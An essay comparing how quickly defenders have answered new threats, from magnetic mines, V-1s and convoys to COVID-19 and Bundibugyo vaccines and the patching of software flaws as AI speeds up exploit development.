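An ordinary sea mine explodes when a ship hits it. A magnetic mine can lie on the seabed and explode when a steel hull passing overhead disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Britain had built one during the First World War, according to The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines*, and its scientists studied the magnetism of ships when the country rearmed in the 1930s. In August 1939 the navy was testing ways to sweep magnetic mines, although the government had cut funding for a special ship to destroy them, according to Vernon Link.

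The steamer *Magdapur* hit a mine and sank on 10 September 1939, a week after Britain entered the war. Losses grew, and a prisoner revealed that German submarines were laying magnetic mines, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*. The navy still did not know how large a magnetic disturbance set the mines off, or in which direction. It found out by examining a mine that a German seaplane dropped on the mudflats near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. The Australian War Memorial dates the drop to 23 November, a day later than some other accounts. John Ouvry, a naval officer, disarmed the mine at low tide, and the physicist Albert Wood took its firing mechanism apart in Portsmouth.

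The main defence against magnetic mines was degaussing. Engineers ran an electric cable around a ship's hull, and the current produced a magnetic field that largely cancelled the ship's own. According to a British news bulletin of 8 March 1940, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, degaussing took about three months to develop. It reported that hundreds of ships had the cable by then and that magnetic mines had damaged none of them. The bulletin came from an official news service, which had reason to reassure sailors, but mines never again threatened British shipping as badly as they had in the first months of the war. By the end of March they had sunk about 430,000 tons of shipping.

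The response took about six months. For the first two and a half, the navy had no mine to examine. Once it had one, it could move quickly because of years of earlier research on ships' magnetism.

### The V-1 flying bomb

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosive. Allied intelligence learned of it in late 1942, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Bombers began attacking its launch sites in France on 5 December 1943. Eleven days later, Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, submitted an outline plan for shooting the missiles down. *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948) describes what happened next.

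The first four bombs landed on 13 June 1944, and the main attack began two days later. In its first 24 hours, 144 bombs crossed the coast and 73 reached Greater London. Hill's staff had expected to need 18 to 25 days to move their guns into place south of London, but thanks to earlier preparations they took five. The plan's one serious mistake was the Air Ministry's prediction that the bombs would fly at 6,000 feet or more. They came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, which was too high for light guns and left heavy-gun crews too little time to aim by hand. Guns and fighters also got in each other's way. By mid-July about half the bombs that crossed the coast were still reaching London, and the attack had killed about 3,000 people.

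Better equipment had begun to arrive in late June, including the American SCR-584 gun-aiming radar and improved predictors, machines that calculated where to aim. The gunners could also get proximity fuzes, which use a small radio device to explode a shell near its target. But they could not fire these shells over inland Kent and Surrey because the shells endangered the people below. On 13 July one of Hill's officers proposed moving the guns to the coast, where the radar would also have a clearer view and most of the bombs would fall into the sea.

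Hill agreed that afternoon without consulting his superiors. About 23,000 men and women moved, and all the heavy guns were firing from their new positions by dawn on 17 July. The Air Staff reprimanded him for acting alone.

At first the results were worse than the week before, because the new gun belt divided the area where fighters could attack the bombs. In the first six days, 204 of 473 bombs (43%) reached London. The gunners shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their zone in their first week on the coast and 74% in the last week, according to official figures reported in Papers Past. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached England. The defences brought down 90, including 65 shot down by the guns alone, and four reached London.

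The defence had mastered the V-1 about 11 weeks after the first bomb landed. A few days later, Allied armies captured the launch sites and ended the main attack. About half of the 2,300 bombs that the government counted as reaching the London region had landed before the guns moved. Hill had an interest in defending his decision to move them, but the gunners' results support it.

### Convoys in 1917

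Britain already had a remedy for submarine attacks on merchant ships in the convoy, a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. Navies had used convoys since the age of sail. On 1 February 1917, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its submarines attacked merchant ships of any nationality. Submarines had sunk an average of 268,500 tons of shipping a month in late 1916, but they sank 464,000 tons in February and 831,000 in April. These figures come from the memoir of Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1917.

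Jellicoe had several objections to convoys. Every ship would have to travel at the speed of the slowest, and ports would clog when many ships arrived at once. In February, experienced merchant captains told the navy that no more than two or three of their ships could safely keep formation. Above all, Jellicoe lacked escorts. He calculated that ships bound for Britain across the Atlantic would need 81 destroyers and sloops (a smaller type of warship), and he had 40 for patrols and escorts of every kind.

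Small convoys were already succeeding on the shorter route to France. From March, ships carrying coal crossed the Channel in groups, mostly escorted by armed trawlers. By the end of August they had made 8,825 crossings and lost 14 ships, or 0.16%. Jellicoe attributed some of the low losses to the short passages, which the ships could make largely at night. After the losses of April he ordered a trial convoy from Gibraltar, which reached Britain in May with less trouble than the captains had predicted. The first regular Atlantic convoy sailed on 24 May, 112 days after the unrestricted campaign began.

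Convoys save ships partly because a convoy is harder to find than the same ships sailing separately. Suppose submarines have a 10% chance of finding any ship that crosses the area they patrol, and a convoy of 25 ships is no easier to find than a single ship. If the 25 ships sail separately, submarines find 2.5 of them on average, and if they sink every ship they find, the loss rate is 10%. If the ships sail together, submarines find them on only one crossing in ten. Even if the submarines then sink 2.5 ships before the escorts drive them off, the average loss is 0.25 ships per crossing, or 1%. A real convoy is somewhat easier to spot than one ship, so this overstates the benefit a little.

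The actual figures were similar. By the end of November 1917, 1,280 ships had sailed in convoy from New York and Hampton Roads, Virginia, and 11 had sunk. *The Submarine War*, a November 1918 news report on Papers Past, gives a loss rate of about 10% before convoys and about 1% afterwards.

The navy could have started a partial convoy system earlier, although Jellicoe maintained that it had started convoys as soon as it had enough escorts. In July 1917 it was running them with 43 destroyers and sloops, about half the number he had thought necessary for the homeward trade. The convoys protected only part of that trade at first, however, and 11 of the destroyers were American.

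### The American coast in 1942

Britain organised convoys soon after war broke out in September 1939 (Gregory, 1994, *Convoy System*). The United States had helped to escort convoys in 1917, but it had none along its own coast when German submarines attacked there on 13 January 1942. By April the submarines had sunk nearly 200 merchant ships off the east coast, according to the marine archaeologist Hoyt. *Beating Drumbeat* (Miller, Jappert and Jackson, 2023) puts the total for all American waters at 585 ships by the end of July, while Germany lost six submarines.

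The American navy was short of escorts. In March 1942 a planning conference estimated that coastal convoys would need 31 destroyers and 47 smaller escorts. The command responsible for the coast had three borrowed destroyers and eight small craft, according to the war diary of the Eastern Sea Frontier (1942).

Historians disagree about how far this excuses the delay. In *Admiral Ernest J. King*, the naval historian Cox (2017) defends King, who headed the navy. Most destroyers were protecting troopships and supplies on their way to Britain, and King and his commanders reasoned that a poorly guarded convoy would only give submarines more ships to sink at once. Cox still thinks it was arguably arrogant of King to turn down Britain's first offer of small escort ships. Miller and colleagues reply that the British had already learned that ships were safer even in a lightly escorted convoy. A shortage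 of escorts also can't explain why coastal cities kept their lights on for months, which let submarines see passing ships in silhouette. Officials feared that a blackout would hurt tourism.

The first coastal convoy sailed on 14 May. By late August the navy had escorted about 2,000 ships along the Atlantic coast and lost five, or 0.25%, according to Papers Past's *Only Five Sunk from 2000 Escorted Ships*. The submarines moved to waters without convoys. In May about four of them sank 41 ships in and around the Gulf of Mexico, according to an American study republished by ibiblio. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, called off the east coast offensive on 19 July (HistoryNet). The Americans extended convoys to the Gulf and the Caribbean that summer.

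### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq began killing American soldiers with roadside bombs within months of the March 2003 invasion. Many soldiers travelled in Humvees, light vehicles whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. Since the 1970s, South Africa and Rhodesia had built vehicles with V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast to the sides. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the Defense Department had known about both the threat and these vehicles years before the war.

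In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, later known as MRAPs. Officials at home chose to send Humvees with extra armour, which they could get sooner. Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in December 2006, read in a newspaper in spring 2007 that about 300 attacks on MRAPs had killed no Marines. He made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007. About 1,500 were in Iraq by the end of the year, and thousands more followed in 2008. The decision came 27 months after the Marines' request, and the first large deliveries took another eight.

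Roadside bombs in Iraq killed 92 American troops in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008. The new mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, explain only part of this fall, because violence declined across the country after extra American troops arrived and many Sunni tribes turned against the insurgents. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012) that MRAPs saved no more lives than armoured vehicles costing less than a third as much. If they are right, more troops died because the army was slow to replace its most lightly protected vehicles than because it was slow to buy the heaviest ones.

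### Inventing a defence and adopting a known one

| Threat | First use | Working defence existed | Clear effect by | Time from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | May 1915 | June 1915 | about 2 months |
| Magnetic mines | September 1939 | early 1940 | March 1940 | 6 months |
| V-1 flying bombs | June 1944 | July 1944 | August 1944 | 11 weeks |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | February 1917 | before the war | November 1917 | 9 months |
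| Submarines off the US coast | January 1942 | before the war | July 1942 | 6 months |
| Roadside bombs in Iraq | 2003 | 1970s | 2008 | about 5 years |

Having a known remedy did not save time in these cases, even though it needed no development. Defenders took two to six months when they had to build something new, but six months to five years when they only had to adopt an existing remedy. The Americans took 121 days to start coastal convoys in 1942, nine days longer than the British had taken to start Atlantic convoys in 1917, although the Americans already had the British results.

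Six famous cases can't establish a general rule, and "new" is a relative term, since degaussing grew out of earlier research and engineers had developed radar and proximity fuzes before the first V-1 flew. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Few people object to looking for a defence when none exists. If a military isn't using an available remedy, someone has usually decided against it. Jellicoe wanted his destroyers with the main fleet, King wanted his with the troopships, and the Marine Corps had already committed to the Humvee. Each had to give something up before the remedy could spread.

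Scientists can develop a new defence faster when they have information about the weapon, such as the mine from Shoeburyness provided. When a remedy already exists, adoption speeds up once doubters see it work, as they did with the Gibraltar convoy and the 300 attacks on MRAPs. Adoption can also be fast when an organisation has settled the argument over the remedy beforehand, as Britain's prompt start to convoys in 1939 shows.

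### Opponents who adapt

A human enemy can study a defence and plan a way around it, whereas a virus only evolves. When masks improved, the Germans introduced mustard gas, and when ships began sailing in coastal convoys, the U-boats moved to the Gulf of Mexico. In July 1944 the Germans began launching V-1s from aircraft, which let the bombs approach from the east and avoid the guns. Hill had to extend his gun line up the coast as far as Great Yarmouth. On Christmas Eve about 50 aircraft launched V-1s towards Manchester, which had no such guns. Thirty of the bombs crossed the coast, but only one hit the city. Germany had meanwhile begun firing the V-2, a rocket that came down too fast for anyone to intercept.

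Against an opponent who keeps adapting, it is useful to measure the share of time a defence works. If defenders need six months to answer each new method of attack, and attackers then need four months to get around the answer, the defence works for four months in every ten. If defenders cut their time to three months, it works for four months in every seven. Making the defence harder to get around can help as much as building it faster.

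Small drones are the current example. In October 2016 a drone belonging to Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held the Iraqi city of Mosul, killed two Kurdish fighters who had brought it down and were taking it apart. By early 2017 the group was dropping grenades from cheap quadcopters sold in shops. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, described a day when about 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance on Mosul. The troops under attack could only fire back with small arms, although the coalition's jets controlled the sky.

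Jamming became the main defence because most small drones depend on a radio link to their pilot. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. Each side switched its drones to new radio frequencies, and the other side then jammed those too. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trail a thin optical fibre many kilometres long. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre, so jamming has no effect. Soldiers responded with shotguns, nets strung over roads, and drones that ram other drones.

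Ukraine has also had to defend its cities against larger Russian attack drones. On 7 September 2025 its air force reported that Russia had launched 810 drones and decoys in one night and that the defences had shot down or jammed 747 of them. This is 92%, almost exactly the share of V-1s that Hill's defences brought down on their best day. But the figure includes decoys, which do little damage, and the defences still did not stop the other 63. Even if the share that gets through stays the same, an attacker can get more drones through by launching more.

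Armies also struggle with the cost of shooting drones down. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland three nights later, NATO jets shot down a few with missiles that cost many times more than the drones. Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

The Pentagon set up a task force in August 2025 to get counter-drone equipment to its forces faster, replacing an office it had created in 2020 for much the same purpose. In December 2025 an American law allowed trained state and local police to disable dangerous drones, a power previously limited to a few federal agencies. The law came nine years after the deaths near Mosul and six months before the football World Cup. Defences remain incomplete because no single device stops radio-controlled, fibre-guided and self-guiding drones alike.

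### How far wartime cases carry over

Armies at war have advantages that most regulators lack. Hill could move 23,000 people on his own authority, at public expense, and learn within a few weeks whether the move had worked. An official who restricted asbestos would have waited decades to see fewer deaths. People also accept more readily that a wartime threat is real, because the danger of a flying bomb is obvious once one has landed. The times in the table are therefore closer to a lower limit on peacetime response times than to a forecast of them.

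Even in wartime, the response to a new weapon can be slow. The Pentagon had ample money in 2005 and saw evidence of the threat from roadside bombs every day, but the people who chose the vehicles did not ride in them. Hill, by contrast, joined the fighter patrols himself, and he credited this with teaching him tactics he could hardly have learned in an office.

The list is also biased towards weapons that someone managed to counter. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, and 81 years later no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Part of the difficulty is that a defence would have to stop almost every warhead. A defence that stops 93% of flying bombs saves a city from most of the damage. With the same success rate against 100 nuclear warheads, about seven get through, and the chance of stopping all 100 is less than one in a thousand (0.93¹⁰⁰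 ≈ 0.0007). The attacker can also add warheads and decoys. The American system in Alaska and California has 44 interceptors and is meant for a small attack, such as one from North Korea. To prevent a larger one, governments rely on treaties and the threat of retaliation.

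## Making tests and vaccines for new diseases

A virus can't plan a way around a defence as an army can, but a vaccine has to meet a higher standard of proof than a gas mask. Doctors give vaccines to healthy people, so developers must first show that a vaccine is safe and that it works, which usually takes up most of the development time. A test for the disease is much quicker to make, because a laboratory can design one within days of reading the pathogen's genome.

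### The steps to a vaccine

Once a laboratory has identified the pathogen, vaccine designers choose which part of it the immune system should learn to recognise (the antigen) and how to get the antigen into the body. They test the candidate vaccine in cells and animals before any human trials. In Phase 1, researchers give the vaccine to a few dozen volunteers to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase 2, they measure the immune response of a few hundred people. In Phase 3, they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. A regulator then reviews the evidence while factories prepare to supply the public. According to *COVID-19 vaccines*, the traditional path takes 10 to 15 years, including 18 to 30 months of laboratory and animal studies.

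Part of this order protects volunteers, since developers should test a dose on 30 people before giving it to 30,000. But much of it only prevents financial loss. A company can set up mass production during Phase 2 if it accepts that it will lose the investment if the vaccine fails. Regulators can review results as they arrive, and developers can run some animal studies alongside Phase 1 if they have used the same technology safely before.

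*Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a study by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, examined how ten COVID-19 vaccines came to market so quickly. Work usually waits between steps for a handover or a committee, and developers cut this idle time from about 12 months in a traditional project to less than three weeks.

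### The failed American test kits

On 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus, WHO published instructions for a test designed in Christian Drosten's laboratory in Berlin. Drosten's team had started work before the release, using the genomes of related viruses.

The CDC designed its own test, which the FDA authorised on 4 February. The CDC then sent kits to state laboratories, many of which found that one of the three components gave a positive signal even when a sample contained no virus. The CDC later blamed contamination and a design flaw. On 26 February the government let the laboratories leave that component out. Hospitals and private laboratories could not use their own tests without emergency authorisation until the FDA relaxed that rule on 29 February.

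The United States lost about three weeks, during which the CDC's laboratories in Atlanta did most of the testing. If infections doubled every six days, they grew about tenfold in 20 days. South Korea, which confirmed its first case on the same day as the United States, authorised a company's test on 4 February and could test more than 10,000 people a day by the end of the month. Both countries had a test design in time, but only South Korea had working kits and many laboratories allowed to use them.

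### The first COVID-19 vaccines

The two fastest vaccines to win approval from a strict regulator after a Phase 3 trial both used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. These vaccines deliver the instructions in tiny droplets of fat, and the body's cells then make the antigen. Designers mainly have to rewrite the instructions to aim such a vaccine at a new virus.

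Moderna, an American company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started human trials five weeks later but finished first.

| Step | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech |
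|---|---|---|
| Genome released to first volunteer | 65 days | 103 days |
| First volunteer to start of Phase 3 | 133 days | 95 days |
| Start of Phase 3 to first results | 112 days | 105 days |
| First results to first authorisation | 32 days (US) | 23 days (Britain) |
| Total | 342 days | 326 days |

Moderna spent two of its 342 days on design and 245 on the trials up to the first results. Pfizer and BioNTech caught up by comparing several candidates at once and then combining Phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. Phase 3 took about three and a half months for both vaccines, while it had taken 26 to 48 months for the four older vaccines that CEPI used for comparison.

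A Phase 3 vaccine trial can't end until enough people have caught the disease. Suppose 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.25% of them fall ill each month. That gives 50 cases a month, so researchers need just over three months to reach 160. If half as many fall ill each month, they need more than six. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial had 170 cases among roughly 44,000 volunteers by its final analysis. Only eight of the 170 had received the vaccine, so it had prevented about 95% of cases. The trial finished sooner because the pandemic was growing fast in autumn 2020.

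Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November 2020, and the FDA's advisers met to discuss them on 10 December. Pfizer did not apply until 20 November because the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose. Forethought cites the gap between the results and the meeting as an example of slow institutional schedules. It suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may explain the gap, but the rule can explain only part of it.

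Britain's regulator, which had been reviewing the data as they came in, authorised the vaccine on 2 December. The FDA authorised it on 11 December. The Americans could have saved about nine days by matching Britain, but doses were so scarce in December that this would have brought forward only the first few million injections, not the whole campaign.

### Earlier research and early orders

Moderna could choose its antigen in two days because of earlier research on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists knew that the immune system should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The protein changes shape during entry, and by 2017 researchers had found small alterations that hold it in its original shape, which produces better antibodies.

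Messenger RNA had also needed years of work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that stopped it from provoking harmful inflammation. In 2016 the American government awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop messenger RNA vaccines against the Zika virus. The 11 months of work in 2020 therefore followed at least 15 years of preparation, much as degaussing had followed years of research on the magnetism of ships.

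Governments removed much of the financial risk for vaccine makers. In May 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. In July, five days before the Phase 3 trial of Pfizer's vaccine began, it agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. AstraZeneca, which was developing a vaccine with the University of Oxford, started commercial production early that summer, during Phase 2 trials. Some vaccine candidates failed, including both of Merck's, which the company abandoned in January 2021 after weak results in early trials.

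The money let companies manufacture early, but they could not make doses as fast as planned. By the end of January 2021, the American government had distributed about 50 million doses, a sixth of the original goal.

China and Russia saved time by authorising vaccines before Phase 3 trials had shown whether they worked. China allowed emergency use of the Sinopharm vaccine on 22 July 2020, 193 days after the release of the genome, based on safety and immune response data. WHO did not list the vaccine for emergency use until May 2021. CEPI found no evident harm from these early authorisations, but regulators could easily have approved a vaccine that produced antibodies yet gave little protection.

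### HIV

American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in June 1981. Scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris reported the virus that causes it, now called HIV, in May 1983.

| Countermeasure | Date | Time since the virus was identified |
|---|---|---|
| First licensed blood test | March 1985 | 1 year 10 months |
| First drug, AZT | March 1987 | 3 years 10 months |
| Effective combination treatment | 1996 | 13 years |
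| Vaccine | none by December 2026 | more than 43 years |

AZT came fairly quickly because a chemist had already made it in 1964 as a possible cancer drug. But HIV mutates so fast that it soon became resistant to any one drug. Doctors overcame this by giving patients three drugs at once, since a virus is unlikely to become resistant to all three at the same time. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

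In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The best result so far came in 2009 from a trial of more than 16,000 people in Thailand, in which the vaccine cut infections by about 31%. Researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa in 2020 because a modified version gave no protection. A vaccine is hard to design because HIV has a vast number of variants and hides its genes inside the DNA of human cells. People also almost never clear the infection naturally, so designers have no successful immune response to copy.

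No amount of money or speed in the later steps of vaccine development helps if nobody knows which antigen to use, as with HIV. A drug now does part of the job of an HIV vaccine. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, for preventing HIV. None of the 2,134 women who received it in an African trial became infected.

### Influenza in 2009

The H1N1 influenza of 2009 posed no such scientific problem, because manufacturers had made influenza vaccines for decades and changed the strain almost every year. The FDA treated the new vaccine as another strain change, so it required only small trials and no Phase 3. It approved the first versions on 15 September, five months after the CDC identified the virus.

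Most manufacturers grew the virus in hens' eggs, and the first strains they received grew poorly. In July, American officials expected about 120 million doses by mid-October. In August they cut this to 45 million, and fewer than 30 million were ready by the end of October. The first Americans outside the trials were vaccinated on 5 October, but infections peaked later that month, before most people could get a dose.

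The approved vaccine took less than half as long as the first COVID-19 vaccine, but it still arrived too late for most people who caught the disease that autumn. Because the large trial was skipped, manufacturing was the slowest step. A faster FDA decision would have helped little, since the factories had few doses to release.

### Ebola

In 2005 scientists at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory and their American colleagues reported that one dose of an experimental vaccine fully protected monkeys against the Zaire species of Ebola virus. A small American company licensed the vaccine in 2010, but human trials did not begin until October 2014. Drug companies saw little prospect of sales because Ebola outbreaks had been small and rare and had occurred in poor countries.

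By October 2014, Ebola had been spreading in West Africa for about ten months. The main vaccine trial began in Guinea in March 2015. Researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and those people's contacts, either at once or three weeks later. In the results published in July 2015, nobody in the groups vaccinated at once fell ill with Ebola ten days or more after entering the trial, while 16 people in the other groups did. By then the epidemic, which killed more than 11,300 people, was fading.

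Another trial, in Liberia, could not show whether the vaccine worked because it ran out of cases. Starting late had thus led to more deaths and made it harder to prove that the vaccine worked. European and American regulators approved the vaccine, now called Ervebo, in late 2019, 14 years after the monkey results. If developers had completed Phases 1 and 2 before 2014, they could have started the efficacy trial as soon as doctors recognised the outbreak.

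### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic pathogen. The G7 governments endorsed the goal and extended it to tests and treatments. CEPI's *What will it take?* points out that a COVID-19 vaccine on this schedule would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded about two million cases. By December it had recorded almost 70 million.

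The plan allows about 30 days to adapt an existing vaccine design and make the first batches, 60 to test them in people, and 10 for the regulator's decision. CEPI estimated that copying the best practice of 2020 at every step would take 250 to 300 days. To reach 100 days, regulators would have to authorise a vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced a good immune response, before anyone knew how many infections it prevented. Phase 3 trials would continue while the vaccine was in use. China did something similar in 2020, but with much less prior evidence about the technology.

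The prior evidence has to come from work on related viruses. Fewer than 30 families of virus are known to cause disease in people, so scientists could develop prototype vaccines for the most threatening ones in advance. In *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues (2025) estimate that a new vaccine would take 100 days if one of known dose and safety already existed for a closely similar virus. They expect it to take at least 150 to 180 days if there is a suitable antigen but little human evidence, and at least 200 to 230 days if the virus is unfamiliar.

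When an experimental vaccine is already in storage, people can get it even sooner. In 2024 Rwanda began vaccinating health workers against Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, within ten days of declaring an outbreak. The vaccine was still unlicensed, and the speed of the rollout does not show that it worked.

Anthony Fauci, who led American research on infectious diseases for 38 years, thinks scientists could probably have a promising vaccine in 100 days. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, he doubts they could complete a 30,000-person trial or make enough doses for everyone in that time. The supply of doses matters for claims about the benefits of the 100 Days Mission. *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts, cites a model in which 100-day vaccines cut the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years from 27.5% to 8.1%. But the model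 assumes that vaccines reach people within 100 days, while the mission promises only a first authorisation and production at scale.

### Bundibugyo virus in 2026

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) was set up to track the mission. According to its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, the target was "not yet achievable in many areas", and large donors had cut their funding. Four months later, an outbreak tested the mission.

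On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Zaire species of Ebola. WHO declared an international emergency two days later. No vaccine against Bundibugyo had been approved, and there was only limited laboratory data on the candidates. The testing machine that frontline clinics used most could detect the Zaire species but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed confirming cases, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026).

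The early vaccine work was fast. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of an Oxford vaccine to start trials. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that volunteers received the first doses 80 days after WHO heard of the outbreak. The same step took more than twice as long in 2014, although developers then had better-studied candidates. At day 100, two vaccines were in Phase 1 and none was ready for use.

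CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) lists several causes of delay largely unrelated to vaccine design. Laboratories had samples from survivors but lacked the agreements to move them across borders, and they had limited capacity for animal studies. CEPI also needed more money for late-stage trials.

Researchers began a trial in October to test whether Ervebo also protects against Bundibugyo. They gave the first participants the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, 197 days after WHO's declaration, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). This was already longer than the 150 to 180 days Kim and colleagues consider possible for such a virus, and the vaccine was still not authorised. By then Congo had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters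 efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

The wait from WHO's emergency declaration to an efficacy trial was hardly shorter in 2026 than in the West African epidemic. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast* puts the earlier wait at six months. In 2026 it was about five months for Ervebo and six and a half for the Oxford vaccine. Much of the improvement came before the declaration, which WHO made 12 days after the first report, compared with 138 days in 2014. The Serum Institute has also made about 620,000 doses in advance, so if the trial result is good, Congo would not have to wait for the first supplies as Americans did in 2009.

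### What AI can shorten

The best-measured time saving from AI came in Pfizer's COVID-19 trial. Before analysing a trial, staff must find and correct errors in its records, which typically takes three to six weeks. According to CEPI, Pfizer used AI tools to have the data ready 22 hours after the last cases were entered. Without this saving of roughly 20 to 41 days, the first authorisation would probably have taken 346 to 367 days instead of 326.

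AI also helps to design antigens and follow the spread of disease. CEPI's *The 100-Day Imperative* describes the use of AI in 2026 to analyse data from the Bundibugyo outbreak. For a familiar kind of virus, better design software can save only a few days, because Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in just two days in 2020. It could save far more time on a virus such as HIV, where vaccine design is still an unsolved problem, or by helping scientists build prototype vaccines before an outbreak.

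A volunteer's immune system takes about 14 to 21 days to respond fully to a dose, and AI doesn't shorten that time. If a vaccine needs two doses 28 days apart, the full response comes 42 to 49 days after the first dose, which leaves only 11 to 18 of the mission's 60 testing days for recruiting people and analysing the results. A single-dose vaccine would free four weeks. Researchers are also looking for early signs in the blood that predict protection, but in August 2026 CEPI said it still could not measure an immune response rapidly. Even with a reliable early sign, researchers would have to wait for people to be exposed to the disease to learn how many infections a vaccine prevents.

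## Getting protection to everyone who needs it

Deployment is the last stage of a response and often the longest. Factories may not make enough of a vaccine, poor countries may not be able to pay for it, and some people distrust it. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, but it may not run on old equipment, and owners may not know their equipment needs it.

### The share protected

The share protected, P(*t*), is the fraction of the people or systems needing a countermeasure that have it at time *t* after it first works. How high this share must rise depends on the threat. If each patient infects three others, an epidemic stops growing once two thirds of people are immune (1 − 1/3). On a hospital's network, every computer needs protection, because a thief can get in through a single unprotected one.

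Suppose half of all users install a fix in the first month, and half of the remainder do so in each month after that. Then the share of users protected after *t* months is P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*). It reaches 50% after one month, 90% after 3.3 months and 99% after 6.6 months. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than three times as long as reaching the first 50%, although no user is unusually slow.

Real users differ, so reaching the last of them takes longer. Suppose 80% of them behave as above, while the other 20% take a year to get halfway. The share still reaches 50% in about six weeks, but it takes a year to reach 90% and more than four years to reach 99%.

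Software fixes show such a tail. The *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), from the telecoms company Verizon, tracked flaws that the US government lists as known targets of attackers. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them. If they had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, 10% would have been open after 180 days and 1% after a year. The actual figures were 20% and 8%.

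### How fast attackers use a published flaw

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The security firm Mandiant estimated that in 2018 and 2019 attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its fix came out. The average fell to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Of the flaws that attackers were first known to have used in 2025, 29% were used on or before the day they were published, up from 24% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck, another security firm.

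Most of the fall from 63 days to five came before AI could write useful attack code, so AI can't have caused it. So far, AI has most clearly reduced the labour needed to develop an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 finding that specialists needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. In 2025 Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the public descriptions of 841 recent flaws. The agents built the vulnerable software and produced a working attack for 428 of the flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. They were attacking software they had set up themselves, which is easier than breaking into a defended company.

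Several attacks in 2026 left defenders almost no time. Researchers disclosed a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on 17 July, and tools for attacking it were public within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*. Attackers were equally quick with a flaw in the online shop software Magento in March, according to MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell*. MacDonald's *Field Notes* describes 17 days of quiet probing before the maker of cPanel, which web hosts use to manage servers, disclosed a flaw in it.

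Most organisations fix flaws much more slowly. Verizon found that they had fixed only about 15% of the listed flaws after 30 days. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that slow companies have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI greatly reduces the effort each attack takes, these companies become worth attacking.

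### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. In the first, a request that reached its memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-built data, which PHP later treated as valid. The second could make PHP use memory that belonged to an earlier request.

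The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing something that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's add-ons, and the security team made decisions by consensus. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

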